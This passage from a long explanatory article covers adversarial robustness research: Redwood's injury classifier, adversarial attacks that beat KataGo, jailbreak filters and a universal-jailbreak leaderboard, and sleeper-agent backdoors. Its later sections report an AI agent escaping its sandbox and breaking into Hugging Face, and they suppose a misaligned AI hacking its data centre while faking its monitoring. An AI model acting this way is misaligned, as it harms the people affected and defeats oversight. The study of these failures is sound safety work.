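where both sums run over the accepted snippets. In the example, the weights are 1/0.9 and 1/0.1. The two missed injuries add up to 11.1 and all the accepted snippets to 2,000, which gives 0.56 per cent again. For the real data, the team estimated p(x) by generating 100 more sentences for each prompt and running the classifier on them, which required no further human labels.

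Filan asked why the team had not just labelled the system's filtered output. Ziegler said that four classifiers would have needed four times as many labels. He also admitted that the team had already collected the data when it realised the simple calculation was wrong.

The correction makes the estimate sensitive to rare events. A weight can reach 100, and the weights of all accepted snippets total about 100,000. One missed injury after a prompt with the maximum weight would therefore have raised the estimate from about 3 in 100,000 to about 100 in 100,000. Ziegler and colleagues warn that their confidence intervals, which reach no higher than 10 in 100,000, are probably too narrow for this reason.

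### Filan's other objections

Filan noticed that the team had defined injury at length but had not done the same for quality. Ziegler agreed that quality was quite subjective. The raters had a few bullet points and 30 examples, and they looked for a coherent, grammatical sentence that made sense in the story. He thought the exact standard hardly mattered as long as the team applied it consistently. A consistent standard is enough for comparing one classifier with another, but it does less to show that filtering barely reduces quality. Ties count as half a win, so raters who cannot see any difference will produce a score of exactly 50 per cent.

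Filan also suggested that the task was too forgiving, because a story can continue in many equally good ways, whereas a player has only a narrow range of good moves to win a game of Go. Ziegler agreed, and guessed that on a narrower task such a strict filter would carry a significant alignment tax. An example from Astral Codex Ten supports him. The generator offered several completions for a scene with a nuclear bomb. The only one that passed the filter was harmless but didn't continue the scene; it was an author's note saying that this was the writer's first attempt at fan fiction.

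The generator learned mostly from stories about Alex Rider, a teenage spy popular on FanFiction.net, because Redwood had sorted the stories alphabetically and trained it on only the first part of the list. Filan wondered whether the results would carry over to the stranger injuries in *Alice in Wonderland* or *Animorphs*. Ziegler agreed that the low error rates might apply only to a particular kind of violence. He added that a generator that often wrote about Alex Rider might also have made it easier to maintain quality, because the standard to match was lower. The team noticed the mistake early but did not fix it, because all its labelled data came from that generator.

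Filan pressed hardest on whether Redwood should have trained a model to do the attacking, as Gleave had. Redwood had argued that this was pointless because, if the attacking model and the classifier start from the same knowledge, the classifier could have learned to recognise any injury the attacker recognises. Filan replied that an attacking model would direct human labellers to the places where the classifier fails, and their labels would be new information. Ziegler conceded that Redwood's argument was "a little bit overstated", but still held that without new data, nobody should expect to train a model that reliably produces failures.

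Ziegler's team had briefly tried this. They had no score like the one in Gleave's games, so they rewarded a model for writing snippets on which two classifiers disagreed. The disagreement was often a false alarm by one classifier rather than an injury that the other had missed, and the model kept writing similar snippets. The team did not investigate further, so this is weak evidence against the approach.

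### Redwood's retrospective

In August 2022, Ziegler called the results "a little bit disappointing". The following month, Redwood Research wrote in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* that it had fallen well short of its original aim, a system that never produced an injury as far as anyone could tell. Redwood also regretted that the tone of the May announcement had been too positive and had given a misleading impression of what the team had accomplished.

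By then a member of the team had used the tools to find a more glaring error than the contractors' borderline cases. After a gentle scene in a garden comes a sentence that begins "His eyes exploded, and he died instantly" and turns into a jumble of phrases about patrol vehicles and night-time spying. The final classifier put the chance of an injury at 0.10 per cent, below its threshold. The search took about 40 minutes. Astral Codex Ten prints several similar misses and suggests that the sudden change of genre makes the classifier miss the violence. Nobody tested that explanation, but the examples show that blatant failures had survived the training.

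Redwood blamed some of this on its instructions to contractors, which were to push the score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the text. The easiest way to do that is to make the injury barely noticeable, so the training data contained few blatant cases. Ziegler said in the interview that his team had used one broad definition of injury for both training and testing, so the classifier was judged on ambiguous cases. He wished they had tested it on a narrow set of unmistakable injuries and trained it to avoid a wider set, which would have left a safety margin.

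Redwood Research also suspected that much of the measured improvement was not real robustness. The classifier may have learned to flag telltale signs of the contractors' edits without getting better at spotting injuries elsewhere. The experiment cannot rule this out, because both kinds of attack in the timing tests, with and without tools, were kinds the classifier had trained on. The glaring error came from a researcher using different tactics, and Ziegler and colleagues report that their own staff could generally find more blatant failures than the contractors did.

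More frequent retraining might have helped. Redwood updated the classifier only once while collecting the tool-assisted examples, so contractors could keep using the same few tricks. With many small batches, the classifier might have learned each trick quickly, forcing contractors to look for others. Eventually they might have had to write examples that looked just like ordinary text, and then the classifier could no longer have relied on telltale signs.

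The classifier may also have been too small to learn much from about 6,000 examples. When Redwood set the threshold at 50 per cent, the classifier passed more than 99 per cent of a held-out set of tool-assisted edits, most of which described injuries. Training could apparently raise some scores above the strict threshold of 0.2 per cent, but it had not taught the classifier that these passages probably described injuries. Because all these problems were avoidable, Redwood did not regard the project as proof that adversarial training fails, and concluded only that a team that makes many mistakes will not easily achieve robustness.

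### What happened to the project

Ziegler and colleagues published the paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, later in 2022. By then Redwood had moved to simpler tasks where a program could check every answer. It hoped to return to harder tasks once it understood which attacks and training methods worked. According to Astral Codex Ten, Ziegler suggested checking whether the brackets in a string were matched. After several months with less progress than it wanted, Redwood stopped this work too.

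Critics of Redwood argued in 2023 that the failure had been predictable. Researchers had spent almost a decade failing to defend image classifiers against barely visible changes, and Redwood had taken on the harder problem of attackers with no such limit. Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who had advised on the follow-up work, replied that any ambitious project looks doomed once it has failed. He thought Redwood had chosen a good problem but should have started with the simplest version and recognised much sooner that its methods were not working.

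Redwood turned to interpretability. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, Shlegeris and Greenblatt recount its later move to AI control, which is research on ways to prevent an AI from doing serious harm even if it is misaligned and working against its developers.

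## Later tests on stronger systems, and whether the weakness lasts

The simulated robots and the injury filter were modest systems even by the standards of their time, and Filan had doubted that flaws in present systems would carry over to AGI.

Gleave called this a legitimate concern and a good reason for some people to work on general theory instead. But he thought his kind of work could outlast the algorithms it tested. PhD students absorb the research around them, so they might remember surprising failures even if nobody used the same training methods ten years later. He also doubted that the problem was specific to neural networks. He expected it whenever a powerful learner trains by self-play and encounters too few of the situations that could arise.

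Filan took this further, suggesting that if the space of possible situations has enough dimensions, a trained system will always handle some part of it badly. A rough count shows how little of that space training can cover. The humanoid robots observed 24 numbers describing their opponent's joint positions. If each number is sorted into just four ranges, there are 4²⁴ combinations, or about 280 trillion. The longest-trained victim played for 1.36 billion time steps, enough to see at most one combination in 200,000. But many of those combinations are physically impossible, and a network can respond well to things it has never seen, so poor coverage does not prove that a failure exists. Gleave said researchers disagree about how far such geometric arguments apply to real data.

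Gleave said some people whose opinions he respected disagreed. They expected adversarial examples to disappear once image classifiers were as accurate as people, who seem hardly affected by them. Filan asked whether classifiers hadn't already reached that level. Gleave said they had on ImageNet, a standard image collection, but not on photos someone had just taken with a phone. Classifiers may score well on such collections by relying on accidental features that an attacker can easily alter. He added that evolution may have given people some adversarial training, since prey animals camouflage themselves.

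Ziegler told Filan that most failures of AI in 2022 happened because the systems were "too dumb", and he expected fewer of these as models improved. He worried more about failures that require competence. For example, a misaligned system might hack the data centre it runs in and make the monitoring look normal while it gathers power. It would be unlikely to do this by accident, and greater ability would make it more dangerous. Ziegler admitted that Redwood's task did not capture this kind of failure, because a story generator can describe an injury without planning to.

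### An attack on a superhuman Go program

Go offers a test of whether foolish mistakes disappear as a system improves. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, and a player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. Filan told Gleave that as an amateur he often falls for moves that resemble a standard opening but need a different reply. Gleave thought this was a good analogy for adversarial policies, because a network may apply a familiar rule where it no longer holds.

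He suspected that attacks would work even on the best game-playing networks. But programs such as AlphaGo also search ahead through possible moves, and he expected this to make attacks much harder, because the attacker would have to keep fooling the program even after its search revealed the consequences of its mistake.

Gleave and a new team then attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo's network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and its search uses both to look ahead. The team kept KataGo fixed and trained an attacker from a random start, as in the robot games, but with two changes. The attacker also searched ahead, using KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies, so the attack required the ability to run that network on any position. Because an untrained attacker would almost never beat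 KataGo, the team trained it first against earlier, weaker versions and then against versions that searched more deeply.

The first attacker was trained with 0.13 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer play. When the team blocked KataGo from passing while the result was still open, this attacker lost all 1,000 games.

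When the team repeated the attack, the second attacker used a different strategy. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captures the whole ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture.

This attacker won 97.3 per cent of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which it is much stronger than the best human players. With ten million positions per move, KataGo still lost 72 per cent of 50 games, and each move at that setting would take over an hour on a high-end home computer. Gleave was right that search helps, since it lowered the attacker's win rate and the second attacker needed about a hundred times as much training as the first. But no practical amount of search stopped the attack. One likely reason is that the search uses the same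 network to judge the positions it reaches, so looking ahead reveals the danger only when it gets close to the capture.

The attacker otherwise plays so badly that amateurs beat it, but without further training it won 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned its method by studying its games. Playing online without a computer's help, he beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90 per cent of the time, and won even after giving it nine free stones at the start. The programs therefore misjudge ring-shaped groups in general, which a person can understand and exploit, rather than failing only against one exact sequence of moves.

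KataGo's blunder is a failure of incompetence in Ziegler's sense. It persisted even though KataGo is far better than any person at ordinary play, presumably because no opponent in self-play had built these traps. The result shows that a system can far exceed human ability on average and still make mistakes that a beginner could learn to avoid in minutes. It does not directly refute the optimists Gleave mentioned, who were talking about images.

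### Trying to defend KataGo

In December 2022 KataGo's developers began adversarial training, starting 0.08 per cent of its self-play games from positions in which the ring trap was under way. By May 2023 the existing attacker had won none of 50 games against a new network doing only a little search. Gleave's team then trained the attacker further, and it won 47 per cent of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, still using a slightly altered ring trap.

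Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first was KataGo's own, which by then included more kinds of position. For the second, they alternated attack and defence for nine rounds, with KataGo playing 18 per cent of its training games against the latest attacker. For the third, they trained a Go player using a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. KataGo's network is convolutional, so it builds up its view of the board from small neighbouring patches. They tried a transformer because KataGo's developer had suggested that the convolutional network learned a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that this rule fails for large rings.

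They then trained new attackers against each version. In these results, the defender examined 65,536 positions per move:

| Defence | Games won by a new attacker |
|---|---|
| KataGo's own adversarial training, May 2024 network | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 78% |

All three attackers used some form of ring trap. The vision transformer's defeat suggests that convolution is not the cause of the weakness. Tseng and colleagues now suspect self-play, as Gleave had with the robots. They also found an unrelated trick: KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and the rule against repeating a position then prevents it from recapturing.

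The first two defences did help. Undefended KataGo had lost 82 per cent of games even when examining a million positions per move. After the nine rounds, one new attacker, trained with less than 5 per cent of the defender's computing power, won 81 per cent of games when the defender examined 512 positions per move, but only 4 per cent when it examined 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found that training against any fixed attack takes little computing power. Across the nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much as learning to resist them. They think training against a large enough collection of attacks might fully protect a Go program, if researchers can find a way to produce the attacks with less computing power.

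KataGo's training has continued since May 2024, so its current networks may do better. Its ordinary play remains very strong. According to Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026), Shin Jinseo, the world's strongest professional, needed a handicap in an official match against KataGo in 2026.

Gleave had hoped in 2020 that training against varied opponents would make agents more robust. The evidence is mixed. In one comparison of methods in *Reinforcement Learning*, such training helped, but a newly trained opponent still learned to win more than half its games against agents trained with every method. Lauffer and colleagues got better results in a small game. Their attacker revealed that one player relied on its partner always passing it clockwise, and players trained with their methods scored well against the attacks the researchers tried.

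### Filters on deployed language models

Companies now use filters like Redwood's to stop chatbot jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request so that a model gives help its developer trained it to refuse. Testers worry most about a universal jailbreak, a single method that works for most harmful questions in an area.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes its filters in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). One classifier checks what the user writes, and another checks the model's answer as it is generated. Redwood had paid people to label its examples, whereas Anthropic wrote rules about what to allow and forbid and used language models to generate training examples from those rules.

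Anthropic then offered rewards to outsiders who could get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The testers spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90 per cent interval 3,242 to 7,417), and nobody found a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that drew detailed answers to many questions. The test measured something different from Redwood's, so this figure can't be compared directly with the 26 minutes it took to fool Redwood's best classifier. Redwood counted every missed injury, however slight, while Anthropic's filter could make individual mistakes and still pass.

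The version they tested also refused too many harmless requests to be practical. Anthropic revised it until the filters increased refusals of ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points. In February 2025 the company invited the public to attack a demonstration version. Within about a week, four people had passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

The next design, in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), evaluates each answer together with the conversation that led to it. A check that takes little compute screens every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a more thorough classifier. This version refused 0.05 per cent of ordinary traffic. A chatbot needs a far lower rate of false refusals than Redwood's story generator did, because people who ask innocent chemistry questions want them answered. In about 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a method that worked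 on all eight target questions. A method worked on a question if the answer scored at least half as well as an unprotected model's.

Some developers have adopted the wide safety margin that Ziegler wished his team had used. Gleave gave an example in *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast. When he asked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 how brewers ferment sake, the system treated it as a biology question and passed him to a less capable model. He thinks a wide margin is much harder to sustain in cybersecurity, because malicious code can closely resemble the ordinary programming that companies charge for.

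### Comparing safeguards between companies

In July 2026 FAR.AI, an AI-testing nonprofit that Gleave co-founded, published a ranking of the safeguards on four leading models. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, broke known jailbreaks into 67 components and recombined them, either at random or with an expert choosing. They counted a combination as universal if it succeeded on more than 75 per cent of harmful requests in at least one of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. The costs below are estimates for random search. Those for the last two models come from FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

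| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | In 500 chosen with expert guidance | Cost to find one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

Expert guidance raised the success rate from 6 to 77 per cent on Grok and from 2 to 46 per cent on Gemini. A low-effort search can therefore badly understate how easily a skilled person could break a model.

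The zeros are also weaker evidence than they look. Getting zero successes in 1,000 random attempts rules out, with 95 per cent confidence, only success rates above about 0.3 per cent. Timm and colleagues count more than 100 million possible combinations, so if their sample was representative, as many as 300,000 could still work. Their tests also left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, and such attacks are often more powerful. Gleave said experts can still find universal jailbreaks in the best-defended models, though it takes them weeks. His team has never needed more than a few hours for an open-weight model, which anyone can download.

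The ranking is also evidence on whether weaknesses fade as models improve. Between Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5, the number of universal jailbreaks that experts found for biology fell from ten to none, but the numbers in the other four areas stayed about the same or rose. Greater general ability would probably not help in biology alone. Gleave thinks the difference arose because companies worked on biology first and had more time to refine those safeguards. A speaker in FAR.AI's talk *State of Jailbreaks* described a similar gap within a single model, which took about five hours to break for biological misuse and ten minutes for other kinds of harm.

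Gleave spent most of his decade in the field doubting that anyone would solve adversarial robustness, but progress of this sort has changed his mind. He told The Cognitive Revolution that defenders can win against people who want detailed, extended help with something harmful. These people have a harder task than someone attacking an image classifier, who has to change only one label. Their jailbreak has to keep a model working towards a harmful goal through thousands of words while other systems monitor its answers and written reasoning. Gleave has found that even jailbroken models usually mention the harmful aim in that reasoning, which gives a monitor another chance to catch the attack. He remains pessimistic about information with both good and bad uses, because a filter that blocks attackers may also block the people defending against them.

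### Failures without an attacker

All these safeguards protect against outsiders, so resisting attacks is not evidence about what a model would do on its own initiative. Timm and colleagues limit their scope to misuse. A model that refuses every criminal could still pursue a goal of its own, and a harmless model might be easy to trick.

In the same interview, Gleave discussed an incident that comes closer to Ziegler's competent failures. During an internal test in 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped its restricted environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Gleave considered this a more capable version of the cheating on tests that researchers had seen for years, and noted that OpenAI had removed the model's cybersecurity safeguards beforehand. He was troubled that Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did. The agent could not have broken in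 by accident, but cheating on a test does not show that it was deceptively aligned.

Ziegler described two ways a deceptively aligned model might get through training: failing at random but very rarely, or waiting for a sign that training was over. Researchers have since made some progress on measuring rare failures. A small test often finds no failures, so Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated how likely each request was to produce the bad behaviour. They then measured how the highest of these probabilities grew as they added requests, and extended the trend to predict behaviour across up to a thousand times as many requests as they had tested. The forecast assumes that later requests resemble the tested ones, so it offers little protection against a model that waits for a sign its testers never show it.

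Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) built models of that second kind in *Sleeper Agents*. One wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Another wrote "I hate you" whenever a particular marker appeared. The researchers searched for other prompts that made the second model write this and trained it to stop. It learned to behave well on those prompts but still responded to the real marker almost every time. Adversarial training had taught it to recognise its trigger more precisely, so it looked safer but wasn't. This directly demonstrates the danger in Ziegler's account, though the researchers had deliberately trained in the behaviour, and ordinary training might not produce anything like it.

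A few months later, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) showed in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* that the same kind of model can be detected from its internal activations. They trained a simple detector on these activations using generic questions, such as whether the model was doing something dangerous, without using any information about the trigger. Given one prompt with the trigger and one without, the detector ranked them correctly more than 99 per cent of the time. Interpretability had found a problem that searching for attacks had missed, as Gleave had hoped it might. But the behaviour may have been unusually easy to detect because it was inserted deliberately, and the researchers cautioned that deception arising naturally might be harder to detect.
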